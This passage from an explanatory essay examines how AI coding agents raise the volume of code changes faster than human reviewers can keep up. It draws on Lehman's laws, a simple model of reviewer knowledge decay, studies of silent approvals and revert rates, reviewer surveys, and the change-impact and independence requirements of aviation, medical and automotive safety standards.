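Lehman never measured familiarity and had no precise measure of the amount of change, and his curve of difficulty against change has no numbers on its axes. His data show steady average growth and trouble after large releases. Conflicts between changes could also cause that trouble, because they multiply faster than the changes themselves, as in the earlier arithmetic. A very large release might therefore go wrong even if everyone understood it.

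The fifth law has also changed. *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution* (Herraiz, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2013) traces the first three laws to a single system, IBM's OS/360. The 1978 version of the fifth was close to a rule for scheduling releases, from a time when companies sent out software by mail and courier. By 1996 it was only the claim that the need to maintain familiarity limits growth, which is more believable but harder to refute.

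Later tests have not settled whether Lehman's fifth law holds. Herraiz and colleagues report that most of the apparent exceptions to Lehman's laws come from open-source projects. One of these is glibc, a basic library that most Linux systems use. In *Studying the laws of software evolution in a long-lived FLOSS project*, Gonzalez-Barahona, Robles and colleagues (2013) examined two decades of its history and concluded that some of the laws may not hold there. Tests of the fifth law have produced contrary evidence, complaints that its wording is too loose to test, and, for a group of web applications, support that was not statistically significant. It is safer to treat the law as a plausible explanation of why large releases are hard on people than as an established regularity.

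### How quickly a reviewer falls behind

A simple invented model, not fitted to any real team, illustrates how quickly a reviewer's knowledge can go out of date. Suppose a system has 200 modules, or separate parts, and a reviewer understands all of them. Every week, people or agents change 40 modules, chosen at random. The reviewer has time to study 10 of the changed modules until she understands them again, so her knowledge of the other 30 is now out of date.

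Let f(t) be the share of modules she understands after t weeks. Of the 200 modules, 160 (or 0.8 of the total) haven't changed, and she understands the same share of those as before. The 10 she has just studied add 0.05. So

f(t+1) = 0.8 f(t) + 0.05

The reviewer starts out understanding all 200 modules. She understands 85 percent of them after one week, 73 percent after two, 63 percent after three and 56 percent after four. The decline keeps slowing and levels off at 25 percent, or 50 modules. At that point, each week's changes affect a fifth of the modules she understands, or 10, and she learns another 10.

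| Modules changed per week | After 1 week | After 4 weeks | After 8 weeks | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 95% | 83% | 72% | 50% |
| 40 | 85% | 56% | 38% | 25% |
| 80 | 65% | 24% | 14% | 12.5% |

The reviewer works equally hard in every row. At 10 changes a week, she stays current. Above that rate, the share of modules she still understands eventually settles at the number she absorbs divided by the number that change, so doubling the rate of change permanently halves her understanding. The size of the system affects only how long the decline takes.

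In the model, a reviewer doesn't understand a module if her knowledge of it is out of date. In practice she may not realize that it is out of date, which is more dangerous than knowing nothing about the module. Suppose a developer deletes the pump's keypad check on Monday. On Tuesday a request to delete the motor check goes to a reviewer who last read the keypad code on Friday. She clearly remembers that the keypad blocks any rate above 300, so she approves the request. If she had known nothing about the keypad code, she would have had to read it before approving.

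### Dividing the system among several reviewers

Four reviewers could take 50 modules each. On average, 10 modules in each set would change every week, which is as many as one person can absorb. Each reviewer would stay current on their own set, so together they would understand every module.

Dividing 200 modules among four reviewers, 50 each, lets them keep up with changes but doesn't solve the problem of interactions. A semantic conflict involves at least two pieces of code, often in different modules. The 200 modules form 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 pairs. Each reviewer knows both modules in 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 of them, so the four together cover 4,900, or about 25 percent. In the other 15,000 pairs, different reviewers know the two modules. With ten reviewers and 20 modules each, the share of pairs in which one reviewer knows both modules drops below 10 percent.

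Suppose one of the pump company's reviewers knows the battery alarm and another knows the start-up routine. The company then has all the knowledge it needs, but whoever approves the change to the warning time has only half of it. That reviewer would think to ask the other only if she already suspected a connection between the alarm and the routine, and that suspicion would have to come from her own working model.

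Overlapping knowledge helps, but it requires more reading. If the company sorts the modules into four groups and has six reviewers each learn a different pair of groups, then at least one reviewer will know both modules in any pair. Each reviewer now has to keep up with 100 modules and absorb 20 changes a week, twice as many as before. The company would need 120 careful readings a week instead of 40.

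### Testing the assumptions

Real systems are easier to review than this because most pairs of modules never interact. Developers also tend to keep closely related code together, so one person may well know both modules in most of the pairs that matter.

A reviewer doesn't need to know everything about a module either. Well-designed modules have an interface, the part that other code may rely on. People who know only the interface can ignore a change behind it if the interface still does what it did before. This is probably the best reason to think that large systems can change quickly without anyone losing track of them. However, developers also rely on behavior that no interface guarantees. The logging filter in Dias and colleagues' example failed because its author had relied on one library function calling another.

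The model also assumes that any change to a module makes the reviewer's knowledge of it useless, but most edits are too small to do that. Say only 10 of the 40 weekly changes affect anything she needs to know. If she can tell which 10 and studies those, she stays at 100 percent. If she can't tell and picks 10 of the 40 at random, she misses most of the important ones and settles at 57 percent. That is much better than 25 percent, but reaching 100 depends on whether someone can pick out the important changes before reading them closely, and the pump's one-line diff would have looked unimportant.

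Changes also cluster in certain modules. Suppose the same 40 modules change every week and the other 160 never do. The reviewer still understands the 160 and relearns 10 of the 40 each week, so she understands 85 percent of the system. But she understands only a quarter of the modules that are changing, which are the ones she has to review.

The model's assumption that the reviewer starts with full understanding is also unrealistic. Long before AI wrote code, Lehman described large programs as beyond the intellectual grasp of any individual. Storey (2026) likewise argues in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* that software development has never required one person to understand an entire system, only enough shared understanding across the team to change it safely. This is a good argument against demanding that a reviewer know everything, but it doesn't change the level of understanding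 she reaches in the model. A reviewer who starts out understanding 10 percent of the modules also ends up at 25 percent. That level depends on the rate of change, which coding agents can raise, and on how fast she learns.

Some of the assumptions overestimate the reviewer. They assume that she never forgets a module that hasn't changed, and that her tenth module of the week takes no more effort than her first. If Lehman was right that changes take more effort to absorb together than separately, she would cover fewer modules in the weeks when more of them changed.

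### Cognitive debt and intent debt

Storey calls the loss of understanding across a whole team cognitive debt, after technical debt, an older term for the extra work that messy or hurried code causes later. In her more recent definition, in *Cognitive Tours* (Storey, 2026), a team has cognitive debt when its shared understanding of its system is missing or has eroded, so that nobody can confidently explain how the system works or predict what a change will do.

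Intent debt is the lack of a clear record of what the system is for, what limits it must stay within and why its developers built it as they did. Storey locates technical debt in code, cognitive debt in people, and intent debt in documents and other artifacts. The pump has intent debt if its developers included two rate checks on purpose but no comment, test or design note explains why. Storey recommends recording such reasons at the time of the decision, because they can be difficult or impossible to recover later.

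She builds on Naur but expects more from written records than he did. Their views are compatible if records are necessary but not sufficient. Newcomers can't easily rebuild a working model without a written record of the reasons for the design, and Naur's group B shows that such a record may not be enough.

Storey's main example, from her first blog post on the subject, is a student team building a software product in a semester-long entrepreneurship course she taught. By the seventh or eighth week, the team could no longer make even simple changes without breaking something unexpected. The students blamed technical debt, but when Storey went through the problem with them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts of the system were supposed to work together. They hadn't recorded their reasons either, so they had both kinds of debt.

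This example covers a single team, and the diagnosis comes from Storey, who was proposing the concept. She concedes that the code may also have been messy, which could have caused the same breakages. She reports no comparison with a team that worked without AI, so the example can't show how much AI contributed.

Many programmers recognise the description. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviews 76 sources, most of them articles by practitioners, who describe approving code they can't explain, getting lost in their own projects, and avoiding parts of a system they no longer trust. One writes that a problem that takes ten minutes to fix when someone understands the system takes four hours to investigate when nobody does. These accounts are not independent of Storey. Many respond to her post, the number of sources peaked in March 2026, the month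 after the post spread the term, and she is a co-author of the review. The review describes what practitioners say and gives no figures for how common any of the problems are.

Storey also argues that cognitive debt builds up unnoticed. She cites research by Shaw and Nave in which people who accepted AI output with little scrutiny became more confident even when the AI was wrong. Participants in the experiment by Oertel and colleagues judged their own understanding somewhat more accurately. For each extra point they gave it on a scale of one to five, they took about 20 percent less time to find a fault. Even so, 18 of the 33 who gave ratings said they understood their AI-assisted code as well as the code they had written themselves. They were also rating work they had just finished, while a reviewer has to judge a memory that may be months old.

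Some programmers object that cognitive debt is just poor engineering under a new name, and that clear specifications, thorough reviews and good documentation would prevent it. Storey agrees in principle, but argues that AI has made code so easy to produce that even disciplined teams have to slow down deliberately for their understanding to keep pace. That is plausible, but nobody has yet measured how fast a team's understanding erodes or how much faster it does so with AI. One warning sign on Storey's list is that a developer makes a change expecting one result and gets another. As a rough measure, a team could count these surprises for a few months before and after it adopts coding agents.

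## What happens to review when most code is machine-written

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company e-mailed its research and development staff a goal of using AI to double their productivity within twelve months. The company would track progress by counting merged pull requests per engineer per month. It gave outside researchers access to its records, and *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests there from January 2024 to April 2026.

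The company runs an online customer-support platform for other businesses, and it pays for unlimited use of AI coding tools. Over the period, the share of pull requests that it labelled as AI-written rose from almost zero to about 90 percent. The average active developer opened 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61, so the increase didn't come from splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

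AI probably caused much of this increase. He and colleagues measured how each developer's output changed after they began using AI, and compared that with the change over the same months among developers whose use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12 percent at first and kept growing with use. By April 2026 their cautious estimate of the gain was 46 percent. The true size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them. The figures on review are weaker evidence about causes, because they come from one company over time as AI spread, with no comparison group.

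### Silent approvals

The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. It had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review.

The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19 to about 84 percent. He and colleagues also split the human reviews into those in which the reviewer wrote at least one comment and silent approvals, in which the reviewer approved the change and wrote nothing. Reviews with a comment fell from 39 to 21 percent of pull requests, while silent approvals stayed at about half.

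Because the total number of pull requests had tripled, there were many more silent approvals even though their share held steady. The table below gives approximate counts, calculated from the rounded percentages, for every 100 pull requests the company produced before the increase.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A human reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A human approved silently | 50 | 146 |
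| No human reviewed | 11 | 99 |

The number of reviews with a comment rose by two thirds, only slightly more than the number of reviewers, so each reviewer commented on about as many changes as before, on average. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for the kind of reading that produces comments, and to have approved the additional changes without it.

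A rough calculation suggests why. At the pace Fagan recommended for inspections, about 150 lines an hour, one careful reading of everything the average developer changed in a month would have taken 35 hours in early 2025, or about eight hours a week. By April 2026 it would have taken 83 hours, or nineteen hours a week. If every developer read as much as he or she wrote, that would be half the working week. (Reviewers now read faster than IBM's inspectors did, and some of these lines are deletions or generated files that nobody needs to study. The ratio between the two figures matters more than either one.)

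A silent approval is weak evidence about any single change. The reviewer may have read every line and found nothing to object to, or may have talked to the author in person. Half of the company's pull requests were already approved silently when people wrote nearly all the code, and anyone reviewing the pump's one-line battery change would probably have approved it without comment. Comments aren't proof of careful reading either, since many concern names and layout. Some comments counted as human may even be AI text that a developer posted from a personal account. But the trend across the whole company is harder to explain away, because the changes had become larger, which would normally give reviewers more to ask about.

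Reviewers didn't approve machine-written code more readily than other code. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that the AI-labelled ones were as likely as the others to get a human review. They received about 9 percent more human comments and took about 20 percent longer to go from the first human review to the merge. Review therefore seems to be thinning because of the volume of changes. However, the AI label is the company's own and may correlate with differences in difficulty that the researchers couldn't observe.

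Close review also became slower. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of merged changes that received a human comment took more than about 63 hours from first edit to merge. That figure rose to 114 hours at its worst and was still about 73 hours in 2026. For all merged changes, the slowest tenth took more than about 66 hours at the peak, and the figure fell in early 2026 because more changes skipped the queue for close review. Towards the end of the period, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. Shorter waits reduce the number of conflicting changes, as in the earlier arithmetic of pending edits, but the company shortened them by leaving out the human reviewer, who might have noticed a conflict that no test covers.

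### Revert rates

If thinner review had let many more faults into the mainline, a larger share of pull requests should have been reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones. At this company, that share fell slightly. At April 2026 levels of AI use, reverts per developer grew 1.4 times, while all pull requests per developer grew 1.8 times.

He and colleagues also checked whether authors had to repair AI-written changes soon after merging them. In the week after an AI-labelled change, its author was about 5 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other changes. But the author was also about 5 points more likely to open a new feature there, which suggests that the extra bug fixes had more to do with how active the developer was than with faults in the change.

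The researchers reasonably take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The results also give some support to people who think human review never caught much, because the share of changes that no human looked at nearly tripled and nothing visibly broke.

But a revert requires somebody to notice a fault and trace it to a change that is easy to remove. Faults caused by a combination of edits are hard to fix this way. Suppose the pump company discovers that its device no longer refuses a rate of 1,000 millilitres an hour. Neither deletion was wrong by itself, and other edits may have built on both since. A developer would probably write a new check, which would be recorded as a bug fix. At the company in the study, bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than any other kind of change. He and colleagues didn't have the company's records of reported faults, so they can't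 say whether the fixes dealt with old defects or with new ones in AI-written code. Part of the increase may also not be real, because they sorted changes by title and AI tools write more uniform titles than people do.

Faults may also take longer to appear than the period the data cover. The AI-written share climbed most steeply after November 2025, and the data end in April 2026, so most of the machine-written code had been in use for only a few months. The fault that Knight Capital introduced into Power Peg in 2005 did no damage until 2012. When the total number of changes triples and the share reverted falls only slightly, the company is also undoing far more changes a month than before. And a revert count leaves out failures that customers see and code that works but has become harder to change.

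The company was a favourable case because it had no limit on spending for AI tools, a public target and many new repositories. In repositories created since 2022, AI adoption was associated with a 44 percent rise in output. In older ones, the rise was 12 percent and could have been due to chance. Reviewers are most likely to meet undocumented connections in old code, so the flat revert rate is weakest as evidence about the changes that most require a working model of the code.

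### What reviewers report

To learn what it is like to review such code, which records of this kind don't show, Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company, most of whom had especially heavy review loads. They followed up with a survey in July and August 2026 and analysed 2,590 responses. About 9 percent of the people they e-mailed replied, and people with complaints may have been more likely to reply. Respondents also had to rely on memory to compare reviewing now with reviewing before AI wrote much of the code.

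| What reviewers encounter | At least half the time | More often than before AI | Less often |
|---|---|---|---|
| A change that is too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| Their own review was less thorough than they wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| Extra time spent on a poorly explained change | 34% | 42% | 25% |
| Code that is subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| An author who can't explain or justify a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |
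| A change without evidence of adequate testing | 40% | 34% | 34% |
| A description without the needed context | 33% | 20% | 47% |

AI tools readily write descriptions of code changes, and reviewers now lack context less often than before. Respondents also did not see more untested changes.

The subtly incorrect code is more worrying because it resembles the faults that come from interacting edits. It passes its tests and solves the reported problem, but does harm somewhere else. One interviewee described an AI-written fix to mail software that would have made viewing messages worse for almost everyone. The team realized this only after the code was in the mainline.

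Another said that, at the current rate of change, it is very difficult to know how parts of the system depend on each other and what a change will do further along. The problem was worse on a third interviewee's team, which had several pull requests open at once that relied on each other, and nobody could know what merging one of them would do. We would expect this if pending changes multiply and reviewers' knowledge goes out of date, but these accounts come from two people at one company, and the survey didn't ask about the problem directly.

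The interviewees were generally gloomier than the survey respondents. For example, they complained of seeing the same mistakes repeatedly, while such repetition had become less common according to the survey. Since Newman and colleagues chose most interviewees for their heavy load, the interviews probably describe the worst-affected reviewers. These reviewers may also be the people a company relies on to know how its system fits together.

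In the survey, 71 percent of respondents agreed that their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14 percent disagreed. This could be an improvement, because a reviewer who no longer has to point out untidy code and small logic errors has more time to ask what else a change might affect. Interviewees thought AI tools made this possible, but they also attributed the shift to having too much code to read line by line. Among survey respondents, 56 percent said review drained them more than before, and 24 percent disagreed.

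Eighty-two percent of respondents had used AI to help with their own reviews, and most of them thought it made them better and faster. But none of four measures of AI use was associated with less difficulty keeping up, and people who had used AI for reviews reported slightly more difficulty. The most likely explanation is that overloaded reviewers turn to AI, in which case they might be worse off without it.

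### The missing second person

Before coding agents, a reviewer could usually count on the author to understand the change. The pump developer had to find the setting, read the code around it, decide how to alter it and work out why a test failed. By the time she asked for a review, she knew the change well, and the reviewer provided a second opinion. If an agent did all of this, the reviewer might be the first person to study the change, and would have nobody to ask about it.

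At the company that Newman and colleagues studied, one interviewee asked code authors why they had done something a certain way and heard that the AI had done it and they had left it. When another commented on a change, the author would pass the comment to an agent and bring back whatever it produced. This reviewer ended up coaching the agent through the author, and felt that all the responsibility had shifted to the reviewer.

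The reviewer also finds it harder to tell which authors have understood their work. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries and argue in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* that reviewers may no longer be able to infer effort, understanding or ownership from the code. Tidy code, sensible tests and a clear explanation used to be signs that somebody had thought about the problem, because they took effort to produce. An agent produces them whether or not its user has thought about the problem. One developer whom Newman and colleagues interviewed used to review changes more lightly when they came from colleagues whose code generally worked, but now felt obliged to examine every change as if an intern had written it.

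A made-up example illustrates how much the author's understanding can matter. Suppose an author who has worked through the code has an 80 percent chance of noticing that a change affects something elsewhere, and a reviewer has a 30 percent chance. If they notice things independently, both miss the effect 0.2 × 0.7 = 14 percent of the time. If the author instead directed an agent and knows no more than the reviewer, both miss it 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 percent of the time. To get back to 14 percent, the reviewer's chance would have to rise from 30 to 80 percent, which would require knowing the code as well as the author who had worked through it. But at the company that He and colleagues studied, reviewers had twice as many changes to read.

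The example leaves out the agent, which may do part of the author's old job. It can search every file for uses of a setting before changing it, which a hurried developer might not do, and can report what it found. Whether that adequately replaces a person who knows the code depends on AI reviewers and tests as much as on authors. People who use AI also sometimes understand the code they produce. Participants in Oertel and colleagues' experiment later found most of the faults in code they had written with a chatbot.

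The survey evidence on this is mixed too. Many more respondents said it had become more common for authors to fail to explain their changes than said it had become less common, but three quarters encountered this never or only sometimes. When Newman and colleagues asked how often reviewers lacked the author's reasoning they needed to review effectively, 31 percent said more often than before and 33 percent said less often. Perhaps better written descriptions make up for some of what authors can't say, or perhaps reviewers who look less closely have fewer questions.

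Practitioners surveyed by Rahman and colleagues did not reject a change simply because AI had written it. They were willing to spend time on a change if it had a limited scope, a reason connected to the project, evidence beyond the automated tests, an author who answered questions, and someone to maintain the code after it was merged. When these are missing, the reviewer has to supply them. The researchers call this extra work reviewability debt. They distinguish it from incorrectness because a change can be correct and still give a reviewer no reasonable way to confirm it.

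### Measures reviewers found useful

Newman and colleagues asked respondents which measures they had used or seen in use, and which two had helped most. Twenty-seven percent chose expecting authors to review their own changes before submitting them, and 26 percent chose giving reviewers more information about the author's intent and decisions. Nineteen percent chose documenting unwritten knowledge about the codebase, 16 percent chose encouragement of review by management, and 15 percent chose requiring a change to be ready, for instance to compile and pass its tests, before anyone requests a review. Assigning more people or hours to review and blocking oversized changes each got 11 percent.

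The two favourite measures are both meant to recover what the human author used to provide. Self-review makes it more likely that somebody besides the reviewer has read the code, and a statement of intent at least records the reasons for it. But the rankings only show what people found helpful, not that any measure reduced the number of faults. Authors can also satisfy a self-review rule without learning anything by having a second agent check the first one's work, which the survey item allowed. That may remove plenty of small errors and save the reviewer some time, but it doesn't give the reviewer a human author who understands the code.

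Reviewers also had ways of managing their own attention. The three they ranked highest, almost equally, were concentrating on selected things within a change, setting aside more time, and reviewing a smaller part of the codebase. Respondents may not notice that reviewing a smaller part leaves the company with fewer people who know both sides of any given connection, as the arithmetic of divided modules showed.

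### Comments per line in open-source projects

Open-source projects provide a broader sample, because anyone can count their reviews. Bodkin and colleagues studied 2,135 repositories belonging to 224 organizations that develop AI, comparing the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026. In the last quarter studied, 17 percent of submitted pull requests carried some trace of AI, such as a note added by a coding tool. The true share must be higher, because several tools leave no trace and some ways of merging erase it. The median regular contributor was submitting 2.8 times as much code as in early 2024.

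Human review remained common for most contributors. People other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of changes with no trace of AI, roughly the same as before. The rate for changes with traces of AI was typically 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted repositories by their number of contributors, so a few busy projects may account for it. Review coverage in the repositories studied did not fall as it did in the work by He and colleagues, perhaps because much less of the code was machine-written, or because nobody had told the maintainers to double the number of merges.

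A few very busy accounts are an exception. Bodkin and colleagues identified 42 that each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, which they take as a sign of automation, although they didn't check whether AI had written the code. These accounts' share of merged changes rose from 4.7 to 15.2 percent. Humans reviewed about half of their changes in early 2024, but less than 30 percent by 2026. Among repositories that were active throughout, the rate fell only to about 40 percent.

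The number of comments per changed line fell almost everywhere. In early 2024, human reviewers left about one comment per 250 changed lines on the pull requests they reviewed. By June 2026, they left about one per 550 lines on changes with no trace of AI and one per 700 on changes with a trace.

This measure depends on the size of the changes. Two comments on a 500-line change give a rate of four per thousand lines. If the next change has 1,100 lines and also gets two comments, the rate falls to 1.8, even though the reviewer put in the same effort. The line counts also include generated files and copies of other people's code, which reviewers sensibly skip. Still, if longer changes contain more places where a fault could be, the same effort per change means less checking per line.

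The rate fell by more than half for changes without traces of AI. AI may have written many of these changes too, so the data can't establish that even human-written code now gets less attention.

### Attention and understanding

Comments, approvals and waiting times measure attention. None of these studies asked reviewers to predict what a change would do elsewhere in the system, which would be the way to test their working model of it. The conclusion that reviewers understand less than they used to is inferred from a drop in comments. Bodkin and colleagues say explicitly that these figures don't prove how well reviewers understand the code, whether they fall or hold steady.

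Inferring less understanding from fewer comments requires two assumptions. The first is that fewer comments mean less careful reading. The survey by Newman and colleagues supports this, since far more respondents reported an increase in how often their reviews fell short of what they wanted than reported a decrease. The second assumption, that less careful reading means less understanding, is less certain than it sounds. Among respondents who answered questions about how they use AI in review, 79 percent had it help them understand a change, for example by summarizing it or walking them through it. If those explanations are accurate, reviewers might learn as much in ten minutes as they once did in thirty.

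The survey asked whether code review had become less valuable for maintaining an understanding of the codebase. Forty-three percent agreed and 38 percent disagreed, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Respondents agreed by 62 to 19 percent that review offered fewer opportunities for mentoring, and by 50 to 28 percent that it had become less useful for learning new ways to write code. Since they were willing to report these losses, their roughly even split on understanding is some reason to doubt that understanding has collapsed.

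This result doesn't show that nothing has changed, though. Only 19 percent gave a neutral answer, so most people either noticed a difference or firmly denied one, and review may be getting worse for this purpose in some teams and better in others. One interviewee said people no longer had time to read the code and learn from it during review. Another hesitated to let an agent do reviews because they saw review as the main way of knowing what was happening in the product. Self-assessment is also unreliable here, since people may not notice that their knowledge is out of date.

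Experiments can test understanding directly, but the most relevant ones have studied people writing code rather than reviewing it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin ran randomized trials with developers who were learning a programming library they hadn't used before. Bodkin and colleagues quote their finding that "AI use impairs conceptual understanding, code reading, and debugging abilities", with no significant gain in speed on average. Reviewers also need to read code and find faults, and random assignment makes it much easier to attribute the difference to AI than in any of the surveys or company records. However, learning an unfamiliar library is different from keeping up with a system one has known for years, so the trials apply most directly to authors who use AI to work in code they don't know well.

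*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled experiment in which developers had to change code that someone else had written with AI. The result was more reassuring, with no penalty in maintainability, according to He and colleagues. They contrast it with other studies that link AI-written code to technical debt and weaker understanding.

The results of the two experiments are compatible, because one tested programmers' understanding and the other tested how easily someone else could work with their code. A programmer can learn little from a task and still produce code that a stranger finds easy to extend. The team would then have cognitive debt without much technical debt. It could recover if someone had time to study the code before changing it, but a reviewer with twice as many pull requests as last year may not have that time.

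## What approval has to establish in safety-critical software

A reviewer who approves a pull request may mean that she understands what the change will do to the system. She may mean only that the required evidence exists, such as test results and a second person's review. Or she may be accepting responsibility, on the company's behalf, for any harm the change does. In most software work, approval means some mixture of these, and the reviewer doesn't have to specify which.

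At an infusion pump manufacturer, a quality manager who has never read the code can truthfully certify that every required document is on file, while an engineer who fully understands a change may have no authority to release it. The manufacturer is responsible for the pump whether or not anyone there understood the change. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, states in *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) that the manufacturer keeps ultimate responsibility for showing that the software is fit for use, however it divides the work among sites and contractors.

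That guidance also reports that the agency attributed 242 of 3,140 medical device recalls between 1992 and 1998 to software failures. In 192 of those 242, or 79 percent, someone had introduced the defect while changing the software after its first release, so the software had once been on the market without it. The figures are old, and they don't show how many changes did no harm or how many of the defects came from interactions.

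### What the standards require

DO-178C is the main software standard for aircraft, IEC 62304 for medical devices and ISO 26262 for road vehicles. All three call for competent staff, but none makes approval depend on whether the approver can explain how the system works. They require evidence instead, and they require more of it when a failure could do more harm.

| | DO-178C (aircraft) | IEC 62304 (medical devices) | ISO 26262 (road vehicles) |
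|---|---|---|---|
| Scale of criticality | Level A (a failure could be catastrophic) down to E (no effect on safety) | Class C (death or serious injury possible) down to A (no injury) | ASIL D (most demanding) down to A |
| Before a change | Analyse its impact on everything it alters or affects | Analyse whether it adds a cause of harm and, in classes B and C, whether it could interfere with existing protections | Analyse its effect on safety, after which authorised people accept or reject it |
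| After a change | Repeat the checks that the analysis calls for | Repeat any check that the change has invalidated | Update the affected safety reviews before release |
| Independence | Required for 30 of 71 objectives at level A and 2 of 26 at level D | Not graded by class | Up to a separate department or company for the safety assessment at ASIL D |

The standards depend on traceability, the recorded links between requirements, code and tests. FDA recommends checking these links in both directions. Every element of the design should have code that implements it, and every function and test should trace back to the design and the risk analysis. For software in the two higher classes, IEC 62304 also requires tracing each dangerous situation to the part of the software that could cause it, then to the measure that controls the risk, and finally to the test or review that shows the measure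 works.

For the pump, one such chain would start with an overdose and lead to the limit of 300 millilitres an hour. A developer about to delete a rate check would find that it exists to prevent an overdose. Recording the reason for the code removes some intent debt, but a link from each check to the hazard doesn't show whether the designers wanted two checks or just wrote the same one twice.

### Change impact analysis

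The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) describes how companies can use DO-178C to meet the agency's rules. Before a company modifies software that the agency has already approved, it should conduct a change impact analysis, a documented search for everything the change could affect. The analysis determines how far the modification extends and what the company must verify again.

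A change impact analysis begins by naming the baseline, the released version on which the change will build. It then lists the changes, the problems they correct and any new functions. Next, it covers other items that might have changed, including the hardware, the configuration data, the connections between components and the tools. A new version of a tool counts as a change. A company whose supplier replaces the model behind its coding agent would therefore have a change to analyse even if nobody had modified the aircraft's software.

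For requirements, design and code, the analysis has to cover what the edits affect as well as what people edited. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017) describes the analysis in almost the same words. ARP4754B, a guideline for whole aircraft systems, has a separate label for parts that are affected but not edited. According to Jama Software's *ARP4754B Explained*, it classifies every element as "unmodified and unaffected", "affected", "modified" or "new". The pump's start-up routine would be "affected", but a diff would omit it because a diff lists only what is new or modified.

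At levels A to C, DO-178C also requires the company to show through analysis that its tests exercise the data and control connections between components. The low-battery setting is one such data connection, because the alarm and the start-up routine both read it. EASA notes that this analysis relies on good design practice, such as engineers specifying the dependencies between components. If nobody recorded that the two routines share a setting, whoever does the analysis has to rediscover it.

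So a change impact analysis still requires a working model of the software, because somebody must decide where to search and judge whether an effect matters. The analysis also produces a written claim that others can check, while a silent approval leaves no record of what the reviewer considered. If the written analysis omits the start-up routine, the mistake is visible, and a colleague who knows the battery code might spot it.

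### Independent verification

DO-178C treats verification as independent when someone other than an item's developer checks it. It requires this for 30 objectives at level A, 18 at level B, 5 at level C and 2 at level D. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, counts 43 of the standard's 71 objectives as verification objectives, so most of the work of compliance is checking software rather than writing it.

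ISO 26262 grades reviewers' independence by their organisational distance from the people whose work they review. Some reviews need only a different person, while others need someone from a different team with a different immediate superior. At ASIL D, safety assessors must be independent of the department that made the product in terms of management, resources and release authority. The standard also highly recommends code inspection at ASIL B and above, so part of Fagan's method remains in use in an industry that otherwise uses lightweight review.

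FDA's reason for requiring independence is that it is extremely difficult to validate one's own work. It suggests using an outside company or internal staff who had no part in the design but have "sufficient knowledge to evaluate the project". Those two conditions are hard to meet together because the people who know a system best are usually the ones who built it. Naur's group A, for example, could judge group B's compiler patches because its members had written the original compiler.

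A coding agent makes independence harder to define. A human colleague who checks an agent's change is clearly someone other than the developer. But if the same language model wrote both the change and the tests, two separate sessions might formally count as two developers, yet the code and tests could reflect the same misreading of the requirement. One of FDA's testing principles, that testers should use different tools from coders, applies here, though the agency wrote it long before coding agents existed.

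DO-178C's definition allows a tool to do the work of a human verifier if the result is equivalent. Whether a company may rely on such a tool depends on the rules for tool qualification.

### When a tool needs qualification

Qualifying a tool means showing, with evidence, that people can rely on its output for a particular use. DO-178C requires this when a tool replaces, reduces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output. A companion standard, DO-330, describes how to do it. According to *DO-330/ED-215*, a paper by the programming-tool vendor AdaCore, the committee wanted to encourage automation because tools can be more reliable than people at some kinds of analysis. But it required each tool to be at least as dependable as the manual process it replaces.

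The amount of evidence needed to qualify a tool depends on what an error in the tool could do. DO-330 has five tool qualification levels (TQLs), and TQL-1 is the most demanding.

| Use of the tool | Software level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its output becomes part of the aircraft's software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| It checks software, and its results also justify skipping other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
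| It only checks software | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

The standard sets stricter requirements for tools that write code than for tools that check it, because a tool that writes code can insert a fault, while a checking tool can at worst miss one. To qualify a coding agent for level A software, a company would have to specify what the agent does and verify it about as strictly as the aircraft software itself. That seems infeasible for a language model. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) notes that engineers may find it difficult to describe the behaviour of data-driven systems fully through requirements.

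FAS's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020) responds to a complaint from makers of unmanned aircraft that tool qualification keeps them from using helpful tools and holds back innovation. But a company doesn't have to qualify a code generator if it verifies all the generator's output. EASA applies the same principle to AI. Its 2026 paper says that tools "whose outputs are fully and independently verified may not require qualification", while a tool whose output people rely on without such checks needs qualification in proportion to the risk.

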